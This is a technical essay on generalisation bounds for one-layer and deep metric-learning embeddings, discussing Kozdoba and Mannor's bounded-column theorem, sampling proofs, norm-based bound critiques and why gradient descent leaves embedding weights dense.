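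Another of their rules is that adding all weighted averages of a class's functions, with weights that add up to 1, leaves the class's complexity unchanged. Embeddings of every width produce averages of one-column distances, so one guarantee covers k = 1 to k = 5,000, and someone can choose k by looking at the training loss without weakening the guarantee. The theorem requires the cap a on column length to be fixed in advance, but the trained length is known only afterwards. The usual remedy, which Bartlett and Mendelson use in a proof about decision trees, is to state the bound for many values of a at once and divide the failure probability δ among them. If the cap a = i gets the share 6δ/(π²i²), for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the shares add up to δ. With δ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and a longest column between 9 and 10, this raises the confidence term from 0.015 to 0.022.

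Kozdoba and Mannor present bounds of this type as new to statistical learning theory in general, which seems too strong. Bartlett and Mendelson had already proved a bound for networks with one layer of hidden units between the input and the output, and it does not depend on the number of hidden units. It requires a cap on the weights into each hidden unit, and the absolute values of the output weights must add up to at most 1. An average of k one-column distances has the same structure, with every output weight equal to 1/k. The new step is recognising that the distance between two embedded inputs has this form.

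### Sampling the outputs

The second proof gives a weaker bound but shows more clearly why thousands of extra outputs add so little. A modest random sample of the outputs gives nearly the same distances as the whole embedding.

Take an embedding with k outputs and one training pair. The pair has k one-column distances, and ρ is their mean. Draw l of the outputs at random, allowing repeats, and average only their one-column distances. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy depends on the size of the sample and not on the size of the population. If the one-column distances lie between 0 and 1, Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

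P( |sample average − ρ| > t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−l·t²)

The same sample has to work for all n training pairs. The chance that it fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2n · exp(−l·t²). Choosing

t = √(log 4n) / √l

makes that sum exactly ½. At least half of all possible samples are therefore within t of ρ on every training pair, and the proof needs only one.

With n = 10,000 pairs and l = 1,000 sampled outputs, t is about 0.10, whether the full embedding has 5,000 outputs or 5 million. For comparison, the thresholds S = 0.1 and D = 0.5 are 0.4 apart. The requirement gets harder to meet only slowly as the number of pairs grows, and with a million pairs t is 0.12.

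These figures take abL = 1 and, like Kozdoba and Mannor's lemma, cap a one-column distance at a²b²L². For a sigmoid the cap of 1 is safe, since two outputs between 0 and 1 differ by less than 1. For φ(x) = x it is too low, because the two inputs can give outputs of ab and −ab, whose squared difference is 4a²b². Kozdoba and Mannor state this range themselves in a later remark. With one-column distances between 0 and 4, the same argument gives 0.29 instead of 0.10. The correction changes a constant, and the result still does not depend on k.

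Every sampled column still has length at most a, so the reduced embedding belongs to the bounded-column class with l outputs. The complexity for k outputs is therefore at most the complexity for l outputs plus the sampling error t. For the first of these Kozdoba and Mannor use the bound with the unwanted square root, now √l instead of √k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with abL = 1 and n = 10,000, the two parts are:

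| Sampled outputs l | Complexity with l outputs, √l/√n | Sampling error, 1/√l | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, at l = √n, and each part is then n^(−1/4). The first proof gives n^(−1/2), which is 0.01 for the same 10,000 pairs. Reaching 0.01 at the slower n^(−1/4) rate would take 100 million pairs.

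Both parts are larger than they need to be. The first part still contains the √l that the first proof shows to be an artefact. The second part allows for the sign of every one of the n approximation errors matching its random sign, although nothing suggests that this happens. Kozdoba and Mannor nevertheless expect the sampling argument to extend to other problems better than the first proof, because it needs only that small members of a family can approximate large ones. They propose to study other learning problems by how quickly the approximation error falls with l.

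### The same argument for voting classifiers

The sampling idea comes from *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998), which addressed a similar puzzle about classifiers that combine the votes of many simpler ones, such as decision trees. Boosting trains the trees one after another, concentrating each time on the examples that the earlier trees got wrong. On a dataset of letters with 26 classes, five trees classified every training example correctly and had a test error of 8.4%. With 1,000 trees, which had more than two million decision nodes in total, the test error fell to 3.1%, although a classifier with that many trees and nodes would have been expected to overfit.

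Their explanation uses each example's margin. With two classes, this is the weight of the votes for the correct label minus the weight of the votes for the wrong one. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the vote is correct. Schapire and colleagues proved that the error on new data is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below θ, plus a term that does not depend on the number of voters. In the proof, they draw N voters at random, in proportion to their weights, and replace the full vote with the average of the sample. If N is small, there are few possible samples, so the training data give a reliable estimate of how well every one of them performs. The sampled vote is also close to the full one.

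This is the same method as sampling the outputs of an embedding, yet the voting bound falls at a rate of about 1/√n and the embedding version only at n^(−1/4). Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, set out the original proof in a form that shows why. A vote only needs to have the right sign, so if an example has a margin above θ, the sampled vote misleads only when it is off by more than θ/2, which has probability at most 2 · exp(−θ²N/8). Doubling N squares the exponential, so a sample of order log(n)/θ² is enough. An embedding loss that rises steadily with ρ depends on the distance itself, and doubling l divides the error in that distance by only about 1.4. Pairs that clear their threshold by a wide margin would not need such accuracy, so a sharper version of the sampling proof may exist, though the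 first proof already covers Theorem 4.

Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bound is too loose for quantitative prediction and becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples. They offered it to explain the shape of the curves. They also reported experiments in which other researchers raised the smallest margin in the training set and more often than not increased the test error. For a finite set of possible voters, Larsen and Schalburg later proved an upper bound that does not depend on the size of the ensemble. It matches the known lower bound up to a constant, except perhaps when the number of training examples is exponentially large in the number of possible voters.

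### Neither bound implies the other

The sparse bound and the bounded-column bound can rank the same two matrices in opposite orders. Let φ(x) = x and k = 100, and let u be a vector of length 1. The first matrix has a single nonzero column, 10u. The second has 100 identical columns, each equal to u. Their distance functions are the same:

(1/100) · (10u·(x − x′))² = (1/100) · 100 · (u·(x − x′))² = (u·(x − x′))²

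| | One column of length 10 | 100 identical columns of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1)-norm, t | 10 | 100 |
| Spectral norm, s | 10 | 10 |
| Factor in the sparse bound, st/k | 1 | 10 |
| (2,∞)-norm, a | 10 | 1 |
| Factor in the new bound, a² | 100 | 1 |
| Mean squared column length | 1 | 1 |

The sparse bound is 100 times better for the first matrix and the new bound is 10 times better for the second, so neither bound implies the other. Kozdoba and Mannor reach the same conclusion in general, and describe the sparse bound as suited to embeddings trained with a (2,1) penalty and the new bound as suited to embeddings trained without one.

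The two bounds differ, but for linear embeddings both are weaker versions of a single bound, as the last row of the table suggests. If a column has length c, its one-column distance is c² times that of the unit column in the same direction. So ρ equals the mean squared column length, q, multiplied by a weighted average of one-column distances for columns of length 1. By the rule for weighted averages, the complexity is then of order q·b²/√n, which gives a factor of 1 for both matrices. The mean q is at most a². It is also at most st/k, because the squared lengths add up to at most the longest length times the sum of the lengths, and the longest length is at most the spectral norm. The argument also works for the rectified linear function, max(0, x), since multiplying its input by c > 0 multiplies its output by c.

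It fails for the sigmoid, where making a column ten times longer does not make the output ten times larger, so the two regimes are distinct. An output with a zero column contributes nothing to ρ, and any other output contributes less than 1/k, so an embedding with one long column and 99 zero columns has all its distances below 0.01. To bring a different-class pair to the threshold D = 0.5, more than half of the outputs must have nonzero columns. With a sigmoid, division by k and fixed thresholds, an embedding with only a few long columns cannot fit the data at large k, however good its guarantee.

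### Dividing by k, and the value of φ at zero

Without the division by k, every distance would be k times as large, and the complexity would be ka²b²L²/√n instead of a²b²L²/√n. Dividing by √k would leave a factor of √k. Dividing by k² would make the bound shrink to zero as k grows, but only because the distances would shrink to zero too.

The scaling changes the range of possible distances by the same factor as the complexity, so it does not by itself explain why the theorem's bound is independent of k. Relative to that range, the complexity is of order 1/√n under any of these scalings. The sparse bound would give a value √k times larger when all columns are long and point the same way.

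In practice, the scaling matters through the thresholds. If the division by k is dropped, multiplying S and D by k and dividing λ by k leaves the losses and the guarantee unchanged. If S and D instead stay at 0.1 and 0.5, a linear embedding can still fit with columns shorter by a factor of √k. Then ka² stays constant, so the bound does not grow either. The bound becomes useless only when the columns have fixed length, the sums are not divided by k and the thresholds are fixed. Many embedding methods instead control the scale by rescaling each embedded input to length 1.

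Like Theorem 1, the theorem assumes φ(0) = 0. Both still cover the sigmoid because ρ depends only on differences between outputs. The sigmoid improves the bound, since its steepest slope is ¼ and the factor L² is therefore 1/16. The theorem also covers biases if we add a feature that always equals 1. This makes each bias one more weight in its column and increases b² by 1.

### What a deeper embedding still requires

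Most embeddings in use have many layers, and the theorem extends to them only in part. Kozdoba and Mannor explain in a remark how to combine their argument with the bounds that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved for deep classifiers. The resulting bound depends on the last layer only through its (2,∞)-norm, but it depends on every lower layer through its spectral norm and (2,1)-norm, as in the sparse bound. The published version of the paper, *Two Regimes of Generalization for Non-Linear Metric Learning*, focuses on this case and distinguishes the two regimes roughly by whether the last layer is sparse. Kozdoba and Mannor think the special form of ρ is unlikely to make the (2,∞)-norm sufficient for the lower layers as well.

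A cap on the length of each column does not limit how strongly a wide layer can amplify its input. Suppose a hidden layer contains 100 copies of the same unit, and a column in the next layer gives each copy a weight of 0.1. The column has length 1, since the square root of 100 · 0.1² is 1, but the weights add up to 10, so the weighted sum is ten times the value of one unit. With 10,000 copies and a column of the same length, it is a hundred times that value. The last layer of an embedding does not have this problem because the weights that combine its outputs are fixed at 1/k and add up to 1, so averaging 100 copies of an output gives back the same value.

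Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, turned this copying trick into a theorem about networks of rectified linear units. They measured the weights by taking the length of the longest incoming weight vector in each layer and multiplying these lengths across layers. Replacing a unit with H copies and a unit that averages them leaves the output unchanged but divides this measure by √H. It follows that, with three or more layers, a wide enough network can fit every labelling of any number of points, however small the cap on this measure. Such a cap therefore guarantees nothing about new data. Capping the sum of the absolute weights into each unit does give a guarantee, because copies can then no longer amplify a unit's output, but the paper's bound still doubles with every added layer.

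The same trick fails for the multi-layer bound because that bound uses the spectral norm, and a layer with H identical columns has a spectral norm √H times the length of one column. The bound instead uses the (2,1)-norm to limit how flexible the lower layers are, so extra width there can weaken the guarantee. This affects nearly all the weights in a deep encoder such as FaceNet.

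## What the weights of trained embeddings look like

For a one-layer embedding, the bounded-column guarantee is the same at every width only if the longest column does not get longer as the width grows. Theorem 4 takes that length as given, so whether training keeps it steady has to be tested by experiment. Kozdoba and Mannor measured the length on two datasets, one of digits and one of emails, and the results are clearer for the digits.

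### Handwritten digits, with no penalty

The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 784 pixels each. Kozdoba and Mannor trained linear and sigmoid embeddings with between 1 and 5,000 outputs for 180 passes through the data, although training usually converged after 30 to 50. They repeated every run six times, and the results varied so little that most of the error bars in their plots are invisible. At 5,000 outputs the matrix A has 3.9 million weights, or about 65 for each training image, so one would expect overfitting based on the number of weights.

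Over the whole range of widths, the longest column stayed about the same length, while the (2,1)-norm grew roughly in proportion to k and the spectral norm roughly in proportion to √k.

The (2,1)-norm divided by k is the average column length. If this average is close to the maximum, few columns can be much shorter than the longest. If it were 70% of the maximum, at least 40% of the columns would be more than half as long as the longest. The spectral norm divided by √k is the root-mean-square size of the columns' components along the direction they have most in common. For columns of equal length spread evenly over all 784 directions, this value would be 1/28 of the column length. The measured value was comparable to the column length, so the trained columns overlap heavily in one direction, which is the bad case for the sparse bound.

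Some of this density was unavoidable for the sigmoid embeddings, because a sigmoid embedding with fixed thresholds cannot fit the data at large k with only a few long columns. A linear embedding can, because those columns can get longer as k grows. The linear embeddings were also dense, so their density came from training.

The training and test losses were nearly identical at every width for both kinds of embedding, and the sigmoid embeddings had considerably lower losses than the linear ones. The level of the loss matters as well as the gap, because a collapsed embedding, which maps every image to the same point, also has a gap of zero. With 10 outputs, a sigmoid embedding put same-digit test pairs at an average distance of 0.07. Different-digit pairs fell short of the threshold of 0.5 by an average of 0.12. Kozdoba and Mannor read this as a distance of 0.38, though the true average is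 at least that, since pairs beyond the threshold count as having no shortfall. With one pair in ten from the same class and a ninefold weight on those pairs, these figures give a loss of about 0.17, compared with 0.45 for a collapsed embedding.

### Newsgroup emails, with a penalty on the longest column

The second dataset contained emails from the first ten groups of the 20 Newsgroups collection, each scaled to length 1. A random fifth of the 9,640 emails formed the test set, leaving about 7,700 for training. Kozdoba and Mannor lowered the threshold D to 0.1.

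This second case is regularised, with a penalty to guard against overfitting when features outnumber training examples. The penalty was the squared length of the longest column, multiplied by 0.1/d for sigmoid embeddings and 1/d for linear ones. Both multipliers were chosen for the best test performance at k = 10, so the test losses near that width are biased slightly low.

The weights were dense again, and the (2,1)-norm and the spectral norm grew with k as they did on the digits. This is less surprising than on the digits, because a penalty on the longest column does not push training to shorten the others. The gap between training and test loss was considerable, but it stayed the same from about five outputs upwards. Kozdoba and Mannor could see no relation between an email's position and its group in a two-dimensional plot of the raw word counts, but a 50-output embedding separated the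 groups fairly well on the test emails.

Together the two experiments support the claim that the gap does not grow with k, but they are weaker evidence that bounded columns are the reason. As the previous section showed, averaging alone removes k from the bound, and the cap on column length matters only when d is large. On the digits, d is small enough that a guarantee of order √(d/n), about 0.16 for 30,000 independent pairs, holds however long the columns are. On the emails, d is large and the cap matters, but the penalty imposed the cap. A run on the emails with no penalty would have shown whether gradient descent alone keeps the columns short when short columns are needed.

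*Two Regimes of Generalization for Non-Linear Metric Learning*, the version published at ICLR 2022, uses the same two datasets but makes a different empirical claim. In 2021, Kozdoba and Mannor treated sparse solutions as the result of a penalty. The published version evaluates the bounds for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent and concludes that "both regimes occur naturally on realistic data". It describes the bounded-column guarantee as much the stronger of the two when the last layer is dense. Training therefore often produces a dense last layer, but not always.

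### The value of the bound on these datasets

In the 2021 paper, Kozdoba and Mannor compare the trend of their bound with the trend of the gap and do not work out its numerical value. Theorem 4 hides constants and logarithms, but for a sigmoid embedding the rules from the earlier sections give an explicit version. The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so squaring the difference between two of them multiplies the complexity by at most 2. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼. Each of the two inputs in a pair contributes the complexity of a class of linear functions, which is at most ab/√n. Multiplying these together gives

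ℜₙ(F) ≤ 2 · ¼ · 2 · ab/√n = ab/√n

Here b can be the root-mean-square length of the inputs, which is smaller than the greatest length.

The 60,000 training images make 30,000 independent pairs. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, their pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the average squared pixel is 0.11, the average squared length of an image is 88, and b is about 9.4. Take S = 0, D = 0.5 and λ = 2, so that the loss spans the range from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.01, the guarantee on the gap is then about 0.22a + 0.01, where a is the length of the longest column:

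| Length of the longest column | Guarantee on the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.09 |

The first row shows roughly the shortest column that can put two images at distance 0.5. At that distance, at least one output must differ between the images by 0.71, which for a sigmoid requires weighted sums that differ by 3.5. Two images of typical length are at most 13.3 apart, because pixels are never negative, so the column needs a length of at least 0.27.

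The guarantee is therefore informative only if the longest column is shorter than about 4.5, and even then it is well above the measured gap, which was close to zero. For linear embeddings, the explicit bound from the previous section gives a guarantee of at least 16a², which is below 1 only for columns shorter than 0.25.

The 60,000 images form about 1.8 billion pairs, but these pairs are far from independent because they share the same images. It would therefore be a mistake to put the number of pairs in place of n, which would make these figures look much better by shrinking the main term by a factor of 245.

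The guarantee is weaker for the emails, at about 0.32a + 0.02, because there are only about 3,850 independent pairs and, since D is 0.1, the loss needs a slope of λ = 10 to span the full range. By the same reasoning as for the images, no sigmoid embedding can bring even one pair of emails to the threshold with columns shorter than 0.93, so the guarantee for a working embedding is at least 0.32. This is consistent with the considerable gap on that dataset, but too loose to predict it.

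The bound stays flat as k increases, like the measured gap, whereas the sparse bound and the number of weights both grow.

### Column length and the number of training examples

Kozdoba and Mannor varied k and kept the number of training examples, n, fixed. This matters because a bound of the form a²/√n shrinks with more data only if a does not grow too quickly with n.

In deep classifiers, the norms grow with the size of the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST with training sets of different sizes n, stopping when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell in proportion to about n^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers'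 spectral norms grew in proportion to n. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues, computed from the trained weights, grew at least as fast as n^0.68, whereas a bound based on the number of weights would have shrunk. With sixteen times as much data, the test error falls to about 30% of what it was, while the bounds of Bartlett and Neyshabur become more than six times as large.

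Nagarajan and Kolter found that the distance from the starting point also grows with n under a squared loss, so the growth cannot be due only to cross-entropy always rewarding larger outputs. They also found that two networks that start from the same weights and learn from different samples end up far apart, and that this distance grows with n as well, so recentring the class of networks on a better reference point would not help.

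If the length a of an embedding's longest column grew like n^0.4, where n is the amount of data, then sixteen times as much data would multiply the bound for linear embeddings, which is proportional to a²/√n, by about 2.3. The bound for sigmoid embeddings, which is proportional to a/√n, would fall by only about a quarter, compared with three quarters if a stayed fixed. The linear bound shrinks with more data only if a grows more slowly than n^(1/4), and the sigmoid bound only if a grows more slowly than n^(1/2). The exponent of 0.4 comes from a different quantity in a much deeper network, so this calculation only illustrates how much the growth rate of a could matter.

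Nagarajan and Kolter also built an example that shows how such growth can occur without hurting performance. Each input has a few features that reveal its label y (+1 or −1) and a very large number D of pure noise features with a total squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step on n examples. Its weights on the noise features are then the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

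On a new input, the informative features contribute 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random number with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise weights contain a copy of that input's noise and add about 32y more. Flipping the sign of the noise in every training input changes the output to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier is wrong on all of them. The flipped training set is as likely a sample as the original, since the noise is symmetric.

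In the first example, each trained classifier has a sample on which it fails completely, and these samples are too common to leave out. A uniform bound therefore cannot work, because it has to limit the difference between expected loss and sample loss for every classifier in the class on nearly every sample. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that this remains true even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of which have a tiny test error. In a second example, they trained a network with one layer of 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell like n^(−0.5), but when they moved each training point to the other sphere, the network misclassified all the moved points.

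The theorem and the bounded-column guarantee do not conflict. If a and b stay fixed as n grows, the guarantee's bound goes to zero, and failures of this kind are impossible. In the linear example, the length of the weight vector grows like √n, so it eventually exceeds any fixed cap. Whether a uniform bound can explain an embedding's generalisation therefore depends on whether its columns keep getting longer as n grows.

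There is some reason to expect the columns of a one-layer embedding of the digits to stop growing in length as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter's example needs many more noise features than training examples, so that each example's noise leaves a separate trace in the weights. Each column of the digit embeddings has 784 weights for 60,000 images, which leaves little room for such traces, so the best column and its length should stabilise as the sample grows. The emails, with 15,000 features and 7,700 examples, are closer to that setting, and there the penalty kept the columns short. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their results do not rule out uniform bounds for training with an explicit penalty. Training one-layer embeddings on subsets of the digits, with k fixed, would show whether column length stabilises. This would take little compute, since the longest of the original runs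 took under 150 minutes on one graphics card.

### Evaluations of norm-based bounds since 2019

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes most norm-based bounds as vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing better than random guessing. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that some correlate negatively with actual generalisation, and that others cannot be computed because they contain unknown universal constants. The explicit version above can be computed for a one-layer embedding, and whether its guarantee is vacuous depends on the length of the columns.

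*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that some looseness is unavoidable. Suppose a class of yes-or-no functions can produce every labelling of 1,000 points, and an algorithm trains on 500 of them and learns a function that fits all 500 labels. That function may be the true labelling, in which case its error is 0. Or the algorithm may have picked it at random from the many functions that fit, in which case it is wrong on about half of the unseen points and its error over all 1,000 is about 0.25. The training set and the learned function are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only those two things is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. The paper shows that a failure of this size affects about half of all combinations of algorithm and labelling.

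Even a generalisation bound that uses information about the algorithm cannot be tight for every data source if the algorithm learns some part of a rich class well. In one example with 11 possible labels, any estimate of the loss is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4.

These theorems concern settings that are overparameterised in the sense that no algorithm can learn all the labellings in question from n examples. Having 3.9 million weights does not by itself put an embedding in such a setting. If its columns are short enough for the bounded-column guarantee to be small, the training pairs determine the loss of every embedding in the class fairly well, and an accurate bound is possible. If the columns are long enough to make the guarantee vacuous, the theorems become relevant, and a better formula based on A and the training pairs may not exist. Gastpar and colleagues recommend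 that anyone who proposes a bound state which data sources or algorithms it is meant for. For embeddings, this would mean showing when training keeps the columns short, which Theorem 4 leaves open.

Another criticism of norms is that they can depend heavily on training details that barely affect performance. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another optimiser, at the same learning rate, it stayed near 0.1 and moved up and down. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was nearly the same in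 all three cases.

They connect this with linear regression, where the same norm of the weights can either keep changing with n or level off, depending on which solution the algorithm finds among those that fit the data. How the (2,∞)-norm behaves with more data therefore depends on the optimiser too. Kozdoba and Mannor used only stochastic gradient descent.

Other results of Zhang and Louis are less of a problem here. In networks with normalisation layers, the weights can grow by orders of magnitude without changing the function the network computes, so a bound based on their size can be made arbitrarily loose. This often applies to deep encoders, but not to a one-layer embedding with fixed thresholds, because lengthening its columns changes the distances and the loss.

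Zhang and Louis describe two defences of norm-based measures. The first is that the optimiser affects which solution training finds, and a good measure should reflect this. The second is that the failures come from crude versions of the measures, and newer versions correct for scale. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the learned function changes, but object to large swings when predictions and test error stay the same. They also report that small changes in training still reverse the trends of the corrected versions. Their evidence seems to count against the second defence, at least for deep networks.

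For the narrower purpose here, a better defence is that one can check empirically how tight a bound is in the case at hand. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can do this may not care whether the bound is tight for every algorithm and data source. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds they tested behave better with larger batches than with the single-image batches in their main experiment, and Kozdoba and Mannor formed each batch from two sets of 500 images. For one-layer embeddings of the digits, the bounded-column guarantee has the right trend in k and can be computed, and the usual way of inflating a norm does not work on it, but its dependence on n is untested.

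## Why plain gradient descent leaves the columns dense

Kozdoba and Mannor observed that unregularised training on the digits gives dense weights with bounded columns, but they did not prove that this must happen. Their paper also does not report the learning rate or the size of the initial weights, both of which can affect the outcome. Most of an explanation for linear embeddings follows from the gradient of the loss, but the explanation for sigmoid embeddings relies partly on analogy with simpler networks.

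### How one column moves

Let w be one column of A. It affects the distance between x and x′ only through its own output, so differentiating ρ gives

∂ρ/∂w = (2/k) · [φ(w·x) − φ(w·x′)] · [φ′(w·x) x − φ′(w·x′) x′]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The first bracket is a number, the difference between the two outputs. The second is a vector, the difference between the two inputs when each counts in proportion to the slope of φ at its weighted sum. For a same-class pair, gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this gradient from w, which brings the outputs together. For a different-class pair it adds one, which pushes them apart, until the pair's distance reaches the threshold D.

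With φ(x) = x, k = 10, a learning rate of η = 0.1 and w = (0.6, 0.2), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give outputs of 0.6 and 0.2. The gradient is (2/10) · 0.4 · (1, −1) = (0.08, −0.08). If the inputs are a different-class pair below its threshold, the update moves w to (0.608, 0.192). If they are a same-class pair, which counts nine times as much in Kozdoba and Mannor's loss, it moves w to (0.528, 0.272).

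A (2,1) penalty would shorten every column by the same amount at each step, driving some to zero. The gradient of ρ has no such effect. Same-class pairs do shrink columns, but when φ(x) = x the gradient on a column is proportional to its length, so the column shrinks more slowly as it gets shorter and never reaches zero. A column of zeros would stay at zero, because it gives the same output for both inputs in a pair, but random initial weights do not produce one.

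### One matrix moves every column

For a linear embedding, the update for a whole batch is

w ← (I − (2η/k) · G) w

where I is the identity matrix and G is the average over the batch of s · (x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ. The factor s is 9 for a same-class pair, −1 for a different-class pair below the threshold and 0 for one beyond it. G depends on the distances, and so on all the columns together, but it is the same matrix for each of them. After any number of steps, every column therefore equals P times its initial value, with one matrix P for all k columns. Training can stretch some directions of the input space and shrink others, but it cannot shorten one column and spare another that started in the same direction.

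The remaining differences between columns come from their random initial weights. Suppose these are drawn independently from a normal distribution. If P stretches one direction far more than the rest, a column's final length is proportional to its initial component in that direction. Only about 8% of columns are then shorter than a tenth of the root-mean-square length, and the longest of 5,000 columns is nearly five times as long as the average. If P stretches nine directions equally, which is enough to separate ten digits, the longest is only about twice as long as the average. In both cases, the ratio of longest to average grows with k no faster than √log k.

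Since ρ is an average over the columns, a different-class pair reaches D = 0.5 when its one-column distances average 0.5, and after that it has no effect. The loss therefore fixes a typical column length that does not depend on the width k, and the longest column is only a few times longer. This comes close to proving that the columns of a wide linear embedding are both dense and bounded.

The argument is weaker for the sigmoid, because φ′ differs from column to column and the columns no longer share one matrix. They still follow the same rule from starts drawn from the same distribution, but a few columns can come to dominate if small initial differences grow. A sigmoid embedding dominated by a few columns could not reach the thresholds at large k, so one that fits the data must use many columns. The measurements on the digits support the inference that its columns also stay bounded.

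### The factor 1/k and the mean-field limit

At a fixed learning rate, the factor 2/k makes each column move more slowly in a wider embedding, so training with 5,000 outputs would need about 500 times as many steps as with 10. This does not match the training Kozdoba and Mannor report. On the digits, 50 epochs of 120 batches, or 6,000 steps, were usually enough for convergence. Probably either the learning rate grew with k or the optimiser rescaled the steps.

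Multiplying η by k cancels the factor, and each column then moves at a speed that does not depend on the width. This is the setting of the mean-field description of wide networks. Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, describe it for a network with one hidden layer of H units:

f(x) = (1/H) · Σₕ wₕ σ(θₕ·x)

Here θₕ denotes the weights into unit h, wₕ is the weight out of it, and σ is the rectified linear function. As H grows, the average over units becomes an integral over a distribution of units, and training changes that distribution instead of a list of separate weights.

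The distance function of an embedding is also an average, taken over one-column distances instead of units. If the same limit holds, going from 1,000 to 5,000 outputs only draws a larger sample of columns from the same trained distribution. The average column length then stays the same, while the (2,1)-norm grows like k and the spectral norm like √k, as they did on the digits.

For linear embeddings, we can check the large-k limit directly. The distances depend on A only through M = AAᵀ/k, and when η is proportional to k, the update for M contains M and the data but not k. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same observation about models of the form WWᵀ, where the product's path during training depends only on the product itself. For a random start and large k, the initial M is close to a fixed multiple of the identity,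 so all sufficiently wide linear embeddings begin at nearly the same M and follow nearly the same path. For a sigmoid embedding the limit is an analogy, because the theory Petrini and colleagues describe covers networks with trained output weights, whereas an embedding's are fixed at 1/k.

An adaptive optimiser changes this scaling. Adam, the most common one, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, so a constant factor such as 2/k cancels. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient. Every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by η, so a column of 784 weights moves by up to 28η, whether there are 10 columns or 5,000. The same learning rate can therefore work at every width. But Adam rescales each weight separately, so the columns of a linear embedding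 no longer share one matrix P, and the argument that they are dense no longer applies exactly.

### When the size of the initial weights decides

In some models, gradient descent does find sparse solutions without any penalty. The clearest case is the diagonal linear network, which Woodworth and colleagues solved exactly. It is ordinary linear regression with an unusual choice of weights. The coefficient of feature i is

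βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

and gradient descent adjusts u and v, not β. All the weights u and v start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero.

Suppose there is one training example, with features (1, 2) and target 2. Every β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits it exactly. Of these, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest L2 norm (Euclidean length), and (0, 1) has the smallest L1 norm. Ordinary gradient descent on β, starting from zero, always moves β along the direction (1, 2) and therefore ends at (0.4, 0.8).

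In the diagonal network, βᵢ changes at a speed proportional to uᵢ² + vᵢ². If α is large, these sums barely change during training, so β₁ and β₂ move in the ratio 1 to 2, as in ordinary regression. If α is small, u₁ and u₂ first have to grow, and they grow exponentially at rates proportional to their features. The growth rate of u₂ is twice that of u₁, so u₂ fits the target while u₁ is still small.

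Woodworth and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, training ends at the solution that minimises

Q(β) = α² · Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

provided that it fits the data. For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α makes Q behave like a sum of squares. For large z, q(z) is about |z| log|z|, and as α shrinks, Q approaches a multiple of the sum of absolute values. Minimising Q in the example gives:

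| Initial weight α | β₁ | β₂ | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

The transition is this quick only because one feature is twice as large as the other. With features (1, 1.1) and target 1.1, the solution with the smallest L1 norm is again (0, 1), but β₁ is now roughly α^(2/11), so α must be about 10⁻¹¹ for β₁ to fall to 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues proved that getting close to the smallest L1 norm requires exponentially small initial weights on some problems, whereas a moderately large α is enough to get close to the smallest L2 norm. With three or more layers, the initial weights don't need to be nearly as small.

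If only r of the d true coefficients are nonzero, the solution with the smallest L1 norm needs on the order of r · log d training examples to generalise, while the one with the smallest L2 norm needs on the order of d.

A linear embedding resembles the diagonal network in that M is quadratic in the weights, so small initial weights favour an M with few important directions. This bias towards low rank does not make most columns short. Exponential growth separates the coefficients in the diagonal network because each pair uᵢ, vᵢ belongs to one feature, whereas in an embedding it separates directions of the input space, which all the columns share. Even if one direction dominated, all 5,000 columns would line up with it, at lengths set by their starting values.

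Without a penalty, training also never changes the part of a column that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, because the column's gradient is always a combination of those inputs. The newsgroup data have far more features than training emails, so the initial weights survive in at least 7,300 directions. A new email can have components in those directions, and the leftover weights then add noise to its distances. This is another reason to control column length on that dataset.

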